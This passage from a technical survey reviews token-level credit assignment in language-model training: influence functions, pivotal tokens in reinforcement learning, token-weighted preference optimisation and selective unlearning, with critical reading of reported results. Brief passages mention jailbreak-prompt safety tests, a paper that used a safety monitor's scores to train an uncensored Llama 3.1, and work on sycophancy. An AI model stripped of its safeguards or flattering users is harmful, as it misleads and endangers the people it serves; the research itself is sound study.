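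Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters and divided the influence of a text among its tokens. Let $a$ be the answer to a later question, such as where Lindqvist was born. The influence of training token $t$ is approximately

$$I_t = -\nabla\log p(a)^{\top}\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_t .$$

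Without the matrix in the middle, this expression would give how a small training step on token $t$ would change the log-probability of the answer. The matrix $G$ approximates the curvature of the loss, so it corrects for how easily the parameters move in each direction. The term $\lambda$ keeps the inversion stable.

The token scores are hard to interpret. A gradient at one position also carries information from the rest of the text, so a punctuation mark that gathers information from a sentence may get credit for a fact. The method also highlights the token before the one whose prediction mattered. If learning to predict "George" mattered, it highlights the preceding "President". Grosse and colleagues learned little from whether a token's influence was positive or negative.

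They also tried a more direct version, which estimates what would change if training had left a token out. For a token the model had to predict, this means masking its loss. They found no satisfactory way to remove a token from the input, so they settled for replacing its embedding with zeros.

The factor $1-p$ causes trouble here too. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts and tested whether influence methods could find the documents that had taught each one. The evidence sat on a few tokens, but the trained model predicted those tokens confidently, so their gradients were close to zero. Averaging over the whole document then buried what was left. The remedy is to compute the gradient from the log-odds of the token instead:

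$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) .$$

Using log-odds makes the gradient of "Oslo" ten times as large in the model that has learned the fact, but that of "born" only 1.4 times as large. In one test, a simple gradient comparison found 1% of the right documents. Keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, using log-odds alone raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

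Yu and colleagues also tried this on an existing benchmark of real facts, removing the documents each method ranked highest and retraining the model. Removing the documents chosen by one popular method lowered accuracy by 40% when the method used log-odds and by 8% when it didn't. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference this time, at most six points in either direction. Knowledge may therefore be spread over more tokens in ordinary text than in text written to teach a single invented fact.

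Influence scores do not reliably predict the effect of training on a text. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small models on controlled data and found that high-scoring texts were relevant on average but did not always have the property in question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) updates the model itself instead of using the curvature matrix. It scores each training token by the absolute difference in its log-probability between two updated copies of the model, much as TokenUnlearn does with two versions of the text.

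## Scoring tokens by their effect on the final answer

When training rewards good answers, as in reinforcement learning, a token matters for its effect on the quality of the answer. Scoring tokens by this effect can pick out ones that the earlier methods would ignore, because a token can change an answer without being surprising or factual.

### One reward for the whole answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks the final result of each. A common family of algorithms, called GRPO, turns the rewards $R_i$ into advantages:

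$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} .$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token gets its answer's advantage, so the push on a token is $w_t A_i (1-p_t)$, where the token weight $w_t$ is normally 1. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) argues that this gives a pivotal deduction the same credit as stylistic filler. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found that wrong tokens in otherwise correct answers are often rewarded.

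In theory, giving every token in an answer the same credit is correct on average. If a token doesn't affect the outcome, right and wrong answers follow it in the usual proportions, so the updates that raise its probability and those that lower it cancel out over many samples. But a training batch contains only a few answers to each problem, so these updates rarely cancel within a batch. Weighting tokens can reduce the resulting noise.

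### Sampling continuations before and after a token

The most direct way to score a token is a counterfactual test. The developer cuts the answer off just before the token, lets the model finish it many times and counts how often the result is right. The developer then does the same from just after the token. If $s_t$ is the success rate after token $t$, the token's score is

$$c_t = s_t - s_{t-1} .$$

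If 40 of 100 continuations starting just before a token succeed, and 85 of 100 starting just after it succeed, the token scores +0.45. The scores of all tokens in an answer add up to the answer's result (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus the success rate before the first token.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, calls tokens with large scores pivotal. It shows GPT-4o solving a mathematics problem, with the chance of success estimated from 529 continuations sampled after each token. That chance starts at 0.31. The word "negative", to which GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.31, makes success likely, but a later token with a probability of 0.12 lowers the chance again. Ordinary training on this correct answer would most strongly reinforce the unlikely tokens, including the one that made success less likely.

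Testing every token takes a lot of computation. *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 64 continuations for each token in wrong answers to school mathematics problems, which required an average of 581,425 extra tokens per answer. Harder competition problems required 7.6 million.

Phi-4's developers reduced the sampling needed with a search that splits the answer in two and compares the success rates at the start and end of each part. It drops any part where the rate changes little and keeps splitting the others until it reaches single tokens. If only one of 512 tokens is pivotal, the search estimates the success rate at about ten points instead of 512. It can miss a rise and a fall that cancel out within the same part.

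### Noise, and a limit on the score

The success rate before a token is an average over everything the model might write next. If the model gives the token probability $p$, and the alternatives have an average success rate of $s_{\text{other}}$, then

$$s_{t-1} = p\,s_t + (1-p)\,s_{\text{other}}, \qquad c_t = (1-p)(s_t - s_{\text{other}}) .$$

A token's true score therefore cannot exceed $1-p$ in size. The token that raised the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.85 cannot have had a probability above 0.47. A token that the model was almost sure to write can't change the chance of success much, because the chance before the token already reflects its likely appearance.

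This limit casts doubt on part of *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which looked for tokens where the success rate drops sharply, using seven models and 64 continuations per token. To allow for sampling noise, it counted only drops of more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors, which in practice means at least 0.18. Analyzing the 1,610 answers took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics chips, or about two and a half hours per answer.

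They classify 48% of the cliff tokens in Qwen3-8B's answers as deterministic, meaning the model gave them a probability above 0.99. But such a token can't lower the true success rate by more than 0.01, so the measured drops must be almost entirely noise. At a success rate of one half, about 0.3% of harmless tokens would pass the test by chance, so false positives accumulate in long answers.

Many of the other cliffs are real. Ko and colleagues took wrong answers and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, 60% of the continuations from before the cliff reached the correct answer, compared with 23% of those from after it. More than half of that model's cliffs were tokens other than the most probable one.

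### Training on single pivotal tokens

Phi-4's developers turned pivotal tokens into training pairs. In each pair, the prompt is the question plus the answer so far, and the model learns to prefer a next token that raises the chance of success over one that lowers it. They used only questions with a success rate between 0.2 and 0.8, since pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard questions.

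The rejected token was often not a mistake. In one example, multiplying both sides of an equation by the denominators is as valid as cross-multiplying, but this model succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies.

The table shows scores after ordinary fine-tuning, then after adding pivotal-token pairs, full-length answer pairs chosen by a GPT-4o judge, or both.

| Test | Fine-tuned | Pivotal tokens | Full answers | Both |
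|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |

Pivotal-token training helped most with reasoning, and unlike training on full answers, it didn't damage reading comprehension. However, the two methods used pairs from different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on single tokens.

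### Token weights in preference optimisation

Phi-4 learned from these pairs through direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a model to prefer one response $y^+$ over another $y^-$. It compares the model's probabilities with those of a frozen reference model, usually the starting model. With a weight on each token, a general form that *MuSC* (2025) also uses, the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta\sum_{t\in y^+} w_t\log\frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{ref}}} - \beta\sum_{t\in y^-} w_t\log\frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{ref}}} ,$$

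where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the scale. Ordinary DPO sets every weight to 1. The push on a token has size $\beta\,w_t\,\sigma(-u)\,(1-p_t)$, upwards in the preferred response and downwards in the rejected one.

Suppose DPO trains a model to prefer "Vera Lindqvist was born in Oslo in 1958" over the same sentence with "Bergen" instead of "Oslo". The gradients from the words before the city cancel exactly, because those words and their context are the same in both responses. The words after the city have different contexts, so DPO makes "1958" more likely after "Oslo" and less likely after "Bergen", although the year is correct in both. Token weights could limit the training to the city names.

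Despite its name, token-level DPO does not do this. The method, TDPO, from Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, keeps every weight at 1 and replaces $u$ with $u-\delta$, where

$$\delta = \beta\,D(y^-) - \beta\,D(y^+) .$$

Here $D$ sums, over all positions, how far the model's predictions have moved from the reference model's. *TGDPO* (2025), which uses token-level rewards to guide DPO, found that TDPO performs very similarly to ordinary DPO.

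Three other methods from 2024 get their weights by comparing two models, much as Rho-1 does, but the models differ in what they prefer. Lin, Liang and colleagues train one model on correct solutions and one on wrong ones. In their method, cDPO, the tokens of a rejected solution get the weight $1-s_t$, with

$$s_t = \frac{(p_t^{+})^2/p_t^{-}}{Z} ,$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the two models' probabilities and $Z$ makes the values add up to one over the vocabulary. A token typical of wrong solutions gets a weight near 1. But if the two models agree, the weight is simply $1-p_t$, so cDPO also penalises tokens that are merely unlikely.

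Averaged over three models, cDPO scored 77.2% on GSM8K's school math problems, compared with 70.5% for DPO and 75.4% for RPO, a DPO variant that also trains on the correct solution in the ordinary way. Lin, Liang and colleagues estimate that scoring tokens takes 0.002% of the computation needed to sample continuations. The true figure is higher, because they count a training pass over a whole solution the same as generating one token and leave out the 64 solutions sampled per problem, but the method still takes far less computation than sampling continuations.

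In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) use hard selection. Their method, SePO, trains a small "oracle" model with DPO, scores each token by $\log(p_t^{\text{oracle}}/p_t^{\text{ref}})$, and then trains a larger model on the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in preferred responses and the 30% with the lowest in rejected ones. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 won 15.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard after SePO and 13.5% after DPO. SePO did less well on mathematics and coding, where it beat all competing methods in only 40% of comparisons.

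SePO's gain doesn't seem to come from dropping tokens. On AlpacaEval, another test of open-ended requests, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 8.4% when trained on a tenth of the tokens, 14.8% with half, and about 14.7% with larger shares. Selection may help more when the data is poor. With an older, lower-quality preference dataset, SePO raised the larger Llama's ArenaHard score from 12.0% to 13.6%, while DPO lowered it to 10.6%.

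### Harmlessness and honesty

Some of the largest reported gains are on harmlessness. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, compare a model that favours good responses with one that favours bad ones, and set

$$w_t = \exp\!\left(\mu\cdot\text{clamp}\!\left(\log\frac{p_t^{+}}{p_t^{-}},\,-0.5,\,1.5\right)\right),$$

with $\mu = 1$ in preferred responses and $\mu = -1$ in rejected ones. The clamp limits the weights to between 0.61 and 4.48 in preferred responses and between 0.22 and 1.65 in rejected ones.

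They tried three ways of making the two models: giving one model opposite instructions ("You are a harmless Assistant" and "You are a harmful Assistant"), fine-tuning two copies on good and bad responses, and training two copies with DPO, one with the preferences reversed. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests and jailbreak prompts that Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, labeled safe.

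| Base model | Preference data | DPO | TIS-DPO, instructions | TIS-DPO, fine-tuned | TIS-DPO, DPO-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.4 | 75.9 | 89.6 | 96.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Anthropic-HH | 56.7 | 55.9 | 81.4 | 92.6 |
| Mistral 7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.2 | 80.1 | 93.6 | 98.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Anthropic-HH | 63.3 | 61.8 | 81.4 | 92.6 |

Helpfulness scores on ordinary requests hardly changed on the PKU data. In an example about marketing with hacked customer data, the highest weights went to safety-related words in the good response and to words that promoted misusing the data in the bad one.

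These results call for caution. Both base models score exactly 81.4% and 92.6% on the Anthropic data, and on Llama the instruction version matches TDPO on every measure except the win rate, so the published table may contain copying errors. Safety fell to 21% with random weights, compared with 74.9% with equal weights. But Liu and colleagues describe drawing the random weights from between −0.5 and 1.5, so about a quarter would have been negative and pushed training in the wrong direction. The weights also don't average 1, so some of the gain could come from a change in the overall strength of training.

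Later methods try to avoid training extra models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, prompt the model itself to judge the two responses and derive the token weights from its attention. This requires two extra passes per example. *PORT* (2026) derives weights from the model's logits within a batch, to handle wrong preference labels.

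*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) uses a safety monitor, a model built to detect harmful output as it appears, to score the tokens of rejected PKU-SafeRLHF responses. The paper then uses these scores to train an uncensored Llama 3.1.

There is less evidence on honesty. *TD-DPO* (2026) targets sycophancy in clinical conversations about autism. *GAW-PO* (2026) shows token weights for three rejected answers, including one with invented content and one with a factual error. In the answer with invented content, the weights are high where an invented name begins and low on the tokens that complete it. In the answer with the factual error, "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong, a distinction that a fixed list of bad words could not make.

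### Training on the most uncertain fifth of tokens

Since a token's effect on success cannot exceed $1-p$, the model's uncertainty offers a cheap way to narrow the search. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, apply it to reinforcement learning. They use hard selection, training only on the fifth of tokens in each batch with the highest entropy. (Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning also favours high entropy, but on text that someone else wrote.)

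They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, including AIME 2025, a hard competition, and sampled 16 answers per problem.

| Model | Average, all tokens | Average, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
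| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 11-point gain equals about three problems. The selectively trained models also wrote longer answers (24% longer for the largest model and 61% longer for the middle one), which may explain part of the gain. The method also did better on Llama 3.1 8B, but scores were so low that Wang, Yu and colleagues call the result less convincing.

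Training only on the other 80% of tokens did much worse. This is partly to be expected, because the model is already nearly certain of most of them. In a sample of a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, half had an entropy below 0.01, so ordinary training on them hardly changes the model. The study varied the share of high-entropy tokens but did not compare them with a random 20% of tokens.

Among frequent words, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose". Wang, Yu and colleagues call high-entropy tokens forks, because they often determine which way the reasoning goes. Low-entropy tokens tended to be word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions.

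Later work supports the basic finding. *EP-GRPO* replaced 5% of the tokens in each solution with random alternatives, and accuracy fell more than 3.5 times as much when it replaced the highest-entropy tokens as when it replaced the lowest-entropy ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on 2,048 tokens of mathematics, and the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70% of the change in predictions. He et al. prove that low-entropy tokens can't carry much information about whether the answer will succeed, a limit similar to the one above.

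### Uncertain tokens that do not matter

A high-entropy token can affect the final answer but doesn't necessarily do so. For example, a model may give "thus" and "so" similar probabilities when both lead to the same answer. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens used for planning a solution had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were used for planning. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly terms like "sqrt" and line breaks, while "But" and "Wait" were among the 1% with the lowest probability.

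Ranking tokens by entropy across a whole batch also puts too many tokens from wrong answers in the top fifth, because wrong answers tend to have higher entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same questions and found this difference in all 12 models tested, though it was clear in only ten. *CreditFilter* (2026) points out that ranking across the batch can exclude every token of a confident, correct answer, and ranks tokens within each answer instead.

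*Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, in contrast, found that low-entropy tokens were better to train on, using a different kind of entropy that measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text. Training on the fifth of tokens with the most concentrated attention worked nearly as well as training on all of them, while training on the fifth with the most diffuse attention was unstable.

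A cheaper counterfactual test measures the effect on the answer without sampling continuations. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) hides one token of a finished solution and measures how much the model's prediction of the final answer changes:

$$I_t = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q_t(v)} ,$$

where $P$ is the prediction with the full solution visible and $Q_t$ the prediction with token $t$ hidden. This is perturbation attribution applied to the final answer. However, the rest of the solution stays in place. If "wait" led the model to redo a calculation, the corrected calculation is still visible when "wait" is hidden, so the word may score close to zero.

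### Connecting words and facts

Tokens that decide an answer are often neither facts nor mistakes. Lin, Liang and colleagues studied 200 wrong solutions, half to school problems and half to harder ones, and looked for the token after which almost no continuation succeeded. This decisive token differed from the one people had marked as the error in 65% of the school problems and 87% of the harder ones. It was a function word or punctuation mark in 33 of the 100 solutions in the first set and 28 in the second. In one problem it was "owed", and replacing it with "paid" made a correct answer much more likely.

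The same word can score high in one place and low in another. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) measured how the probabilities of tokens in 400 fixed solutions shifted when the prompt gave the model different information about the outcome. "The", "But" and "So" were among the tokens that most often shifted a lot, while digits usually barely shifted. Even so, in one of the two conditions, "But" shifted noticeably about 6,800 times and hardly at all about 11,300 times.

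Suppose someone asks how old Vera Lindqvist turned in 1990. The model that has learned the facts gives "1958" a probability of 0.85, so that token can score at most +0.15, even though the answer depends on it. "Oslo" would score about zero. A "wait" that makes the model recheck a wrong subtraction could score much higher. Excess loss would miss that "wait" if both models gave it the same low probability, and hiding Lindqvist's name would miss it too, because its probability would barely change. Scoring tokens by their effect on the final answer works well for finding where reasoning changes direction, but poorly for finding the facts a model should unlearn.

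## Applying the forget loss to selected tokens only

Making every token of the forget set unlikely can damage much of what the model should still know. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) used negative preference optimisation (NPO), without a retain term, to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, and model utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. In the conference version of the paper, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues describe a model unlearned with NPO that was asked for a novel by Evelyn Desmet, an author in the retain set, and answered "The Last Refuge" instead of "Crimson Horizon".

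Restricting the forget loss to the words that carry facts does not solve this on its own. When Zhou and colleagues tried this, utility reached only 0.21. The loss on the other words in the forget set still rose, even though no term pushed their probabilities down. This is presumably because all words share the model's parameters. So the choice of forget loss matters as well as the choice of tokens.

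TokenUnlearn chooses which tokens receive the forget loss by hiding part of the text. Other methods choose them using assistant models, grammar, labels from another language model, or the model's own confidence.

### Comparing assistant models

Using a second model to find what to forget goes back to Eldan and Russinovich's *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). They trained a copy of a model further on the Harry Potter books and compared its predictions with the original model's to find the tokens most closely tied to the books.

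Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, took their idea from Rho-1. Their method, Selective Unlearning, typically trains one assistant model on all the data and another on the retain set only. It selects a token if the two assistants give it clearly different probabilities:

$$|p_t^{\text{all}} - p_t^{\text{retain}}| > \gamma .$$

An assistant model trained on text about Vera Lindqvist might give "Oslo" a probability of 0.90, while one that was not might give it 0.02. Both would give "born" about 0.30. The threshold $\gamma$ comes from a search over settings. The method then applies gradient ascent to the selected tokens and the ordinary loss to the retain set.

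However, Selective Unlearning also applies the forget loss to the two tokens on each side of a selected token, because preliminary experiments suggested that this helps remove whole phrases. In the Lindqvist sentence, the windows around "Oslo" and "1958" cover every word except "was". The two facts then receive 17% of the push, barely more than the 13% they get without selection. In short answers like TOFU's, the windows may undo much of the selection.

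The assistants can be as simple as n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences and take up about 20 megabytes. Wan and colleagues tested these and fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral models on TOFU, with 20 authors to forget, and on the news part of MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting BBC articles and the Harry Potter books. The first three columns of scores are for news and show how much text the model repeats word for word, how well it answers questions about the forget set, and how well it answers questions about the retain set. The last two are for TOFU and show the overlap with the correct answers on the forget set and the truth ratio on the retain set.

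| Method | Repeated text ↓ | Forget questions ↓ | Retain questions ↑ | TOFU overlap ↓ | TOFU truth ratio ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Selective, n-gram assistants | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Selective, Mistral assistants | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

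The fairest comparison is with gradient ascent plus a retain loss, which differs mainly in applying the forget loss to all tokens. On news, selecting tokens raised the retain score from 0.17 to 0.20 at most, so nearly two thirds of the original knowledge was still lost. The gain on TOFU's retain set was larger, but gradient ascent on all tokens had higher truth ratios on questions about real authors and world facts. Wan and colleagues call the improvement remarkable, which seems too strong given these results.

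### Thresholds, nouns and labels

SEUL, from *Selective Forgetting* (2024), needs no comparison between models. According to Wan and colleagues, it forgets the parts of a text whose log-probability falls below a threshold, and it was tested only on GPT-Neo, an older family of models. Zhou and colleagues describe another part of the method, in which ChatGPT marks continuous spans of personal information. A threshold works badly on the Lindqvist sentence because, in the model that knows the facts, it would select "born" first, then the second "in" and "was", and only then "1958" and "Oslo".

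FUNDIAL is a variant of UNDIAL, which shifts probability from the token to be forgotten towards the most likely alternatives. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* that FUNDIAL uses spaCy, a language-processing tool, to restrict forgetting to nouns or named entities, on the theory that these hold the core knowledge. A noun mask would find "Oslo" but probably miss "1958", which is a numeral, while an entity mask should find both. Neither mask takes the question into account, so both, like TokenUnlearn, can select an author's name that the answer merely repeats from the question.

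Targeted Information Forgetting, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses another language model to sort the words of an answer into unwanted words and general words. In one of the two ways they tried, they hide one word at a time and DistilBERT, a small model that fills in blanks, predicts it. If the prediction is correct, the word counts as general, and otherwise it counts as unwanted. In an answer about the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, DistilBERT predicted "Idi" instead of "Basil", so his name counted as unwanted.

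ChatGPT can follow more precise instructions. Zhou and colleagues told it to pick only the words needed to answer the question exactly, and to leave out the author's name unless the question asked for it. For the question of where Al-Kuwaiti was born, it picked only "Kuwait City, Kuwait". In three runs on the same 40 questions, 87% to 91% of the words picked in either of any two runs were picked in both. ChatGPT's labels also led to better forgetting than DistilBERT's. But each Harry Potter sample has about 175,000 words, too many for the ChatGPT model they used, so they used DistilBERT instead for MUSE.

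### Lowering a logit instead of a probability

Zhou and colleagues also changed the forget loss. NPO lowers a token's probability, and it can do so by raising the logits of other tokens as well as by lowering the token's own. Their logit preference loss acts only on the logits of the $n$ unwanted tokens:

$$L = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(\beta d), \qquad d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(z_i^{\text{start}} - z_i\right),$$

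where $d$ is how far these logits have fallen, on average, since the start. The push on each unwanted token is $2\sigma(-\beta d)/n$, and every other logit gets no direct push. For "Oslo" and "1958", this starts at 0.5 each, compared with 0.10 and 0.15 under gradient ascent. The factor $1-p$, which weakens gradient ascent on exactly the facts a model knows best, is gone. The loss also saturates. With $\beta = 0.32$, a value that Zhou and colleagues used, the push on each fact is down to about 0.04 once the logits have fallen by 10.

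One weakness of this loss is that a model could in principle reduce it by lowering all its logits equally. This would leave the model's predictions unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

The full method, Targeted Preference Optimization (TPO), adds an ordinary loss on the general words of the forget set. The table lists forget quality, then model utility, on TOFU with ten authors to forget. Before unlearning, utility was 0.76 for Llama 2 and 0.63 for Llama 3.2.

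| Forget loss | Llama 2 7B, all words | Llama 2 7B, unwanted words | Llama 3.2 3B, all words | Llama 3.2 3B, unwanted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.57 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.96 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.02 |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.22 / 0.56 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.22 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.44 |
| TPO | | 0.96 / 0.67 | | 0.54 / 0.54 |
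| TPO + retain loss | | 0.80 / 0.70 | | 0.55 / 0.61 |

TPO forgets well and keeps much higher utility than NPO, especially without a retain loss. Using the labels alone has less consistent effects. It made gradient ascent work on Llama 2 but not on Llama 3.2, where it also lowered NPO's forget quality from 0.63 to 0.02.

On news articles, TPO with a retain loss left most of the knowledge in place. The score on questions about the forget set fell from 63.7 to 54.7, while a model never trained on those articles scored 31.7. Zhou and colleagues say that the method may not suit WMDP, because hazardous knowledge is spread over the distribution of words rather than confined to particular tokens.

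### Confidence weights as a brake

The factor $1/p$ that Wang and colleagues blame for excessive unlearning exceeded $10^{17}$ after about 30 steps in one of their gradient ascent runs. Their remedy, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), multiplies each token's forget loss by a power of its current probability:

$$L_{\text{WGA}} = \sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)^{\alpha}\log p_t .$$

Training minimises this sum, which pushes on each token with strength $p^\alpha(1-p)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight exactly cancels the factor $1/p$, so the loss is DFT with the sign reversed.

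| Token | p, fact known | Push, gradient ascent | Push, weighted by p |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| born | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| in | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Oslo | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| in | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1958 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Total | | 1.90 | 0.97 |

The weight raises the facts' share of the push only from about 13% to about 23%, so it selects tokens weakly. It is much better at reducing the push as a token becomes unlikely. When the probability of "Oslo" has fallen to 0.01, gradient ascent pushes with a strength of 0.99 and the weighted version with 0.01. Wang and colleagues compare the weight to early stopping and note that even plain gradient ascent can do more good than harm in roughly its first 20 steps.

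A larger exponent weakens the push sooner as a token's probability falls. Wang and colleagues used $\alpha = 5$ for forgetting two or ten authors, which makes the push on a token about 230 times weaker at a probability of 0.2 than at 0.9. In the Lindqvist sentence, this exponent gives the facts 59% of the push, but only because the model predicts them more confidently than most of the other words.

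NPO has a similar brake, but it computes one weight for the whole answer from the answer's probability now ($P$) and before unlearning ($P_0$):

$$w = \frac{2P^\beta}{P^\beta + P_0^\beta} .$$

Every answer starts with a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely. Wang and colleagues also tried a version called TNPO that applies the formula to each token separately. The table gives extraction strength for Llama 2 7B after forgetting ten authors. All the runs included a term that kept predictions on other data close to the original model's.

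| Method | Retain set ↑ | Forget set ↓ |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| TNPO | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| WGA | 0.47 | 0.01 |

NPO reduces the weight on an answer as the model forgets it. TNPO does this for each token separately, which improved both scores a great deal, although Wang and colleagues also tuned $\beta$ separately for the two versions. TNPO starts with the same weight on every token, so its initial weights don't identify which tokens carry facts. The benefit seems to come from letting unlearning stop at a different time for each token.

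### A forget loss with a minimum

The stop-gradient in the WGA formula matters. If the training code differentiates through the weight, it minimises

$$f(p) = p^\beta\log p$$

itself, with $\beta$ in the role of $\alpha$. The derivative with respect to the token's logit is then

$$p^\beta(1-p)(1+\beta\log p),$$

which has an extra factor of $1+\beta\log p$. This factor is zero at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$, where the loss has its minimum. The minimum lies at about 0.37 for $\beta = 1$ and at about 0.007 for $\beta = 0.2$. Above it, training lowers the token's probability. Below it, the factor is negative and training raises the probability again. With $\beta = 1$, the loss would actually make "born" more likely, because its probability starts at 0.30.

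With the weight $p^\beta$ held constant, the token keeps getting less likely, but more and more slowly. This is because the gradient of $\log p$ times the constant weight equals the gradient of $p^\beta/\beta$, a function whose minimum is at $p = 0$. Both versions of the loss are bounded below, unlike the gradient ascent loss. Yüce and colleagues, who learn token weights during unlearning, need such a bound to prove that their method can recover the right tokens.

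A minimum probability above zero makes sense if the goal is to match a model that never saw the forget set, since such a model can still guess some of the facts. Koh and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on TOFU and found that a model never trained on the 20 authors gave the key words in their answers an average probability of 0.415, compared with 0.957 for the model that had learned them. But a single minimum cannot suit every token. A model that never saw the fact gives "Oslo" a probability of only 0.02, so stopping at 0.37 would leave the unlearned model much more likely to produce it.

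### Saturation and importance

*Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates two reasons for giving a token more weight. Saturation is how far the model has already forgotten the token, so a token that is still likely gets more weight. Importance is how much the token matters to the content to be forgotten. WGA and NPO use only saturation.

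To test importance directly, Yang and colleagues labelled every token in TOFU by hand as important or unimportant. Four team members reviewed each example, and a label counted if at least half of them agreed. The importance rule gives important tokens a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.3 throughout the run. The saturation rule sets the weight to $p/(p+1)$. They also multiplied the two weights together, using 0.6 and 0.4 for importance. The table gives extraction strength on the retain set and then on the forget set, with two authors to forget.

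| Weights | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.166 / 0.045 | 0.408 / 0.092 |
| Saturation | 0.128 / 0.006 | 0.386 / 0.057 |
| Both | 0.171 / 0.033 | 0.428 / 0.065 |

In this test, weighting tokens by importance led to slightly better retention, while weighting them by saturation led to more forgetting. Yang and colleagues report the opposite pattern in their wider comparison, so the strengths of each rule may depend on the settings. Combining the two rules gave the best retention but not the best forgetting. Knowing which tokens were important had only a modest effect, even when people had labeled them, but the weights differed by a factor of less than 2.4, so this was a mild form of selection.

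The tokens annotated as important also tended to be among the less likely tokens in an answer, so a program could weight tokens by $1-p$ instead of using the labels. But the evidence is partly circular, because Yang and colleagues gathered these statistics throughout unlearning runs with the importance rule, which itself lowers the probability of the labelled tokens most.

Their final method, SatImp, multiplies the two simplified weights:

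$$w_t = p_t^{\beta_1}(1-p_t)^{\beta_2} .$$

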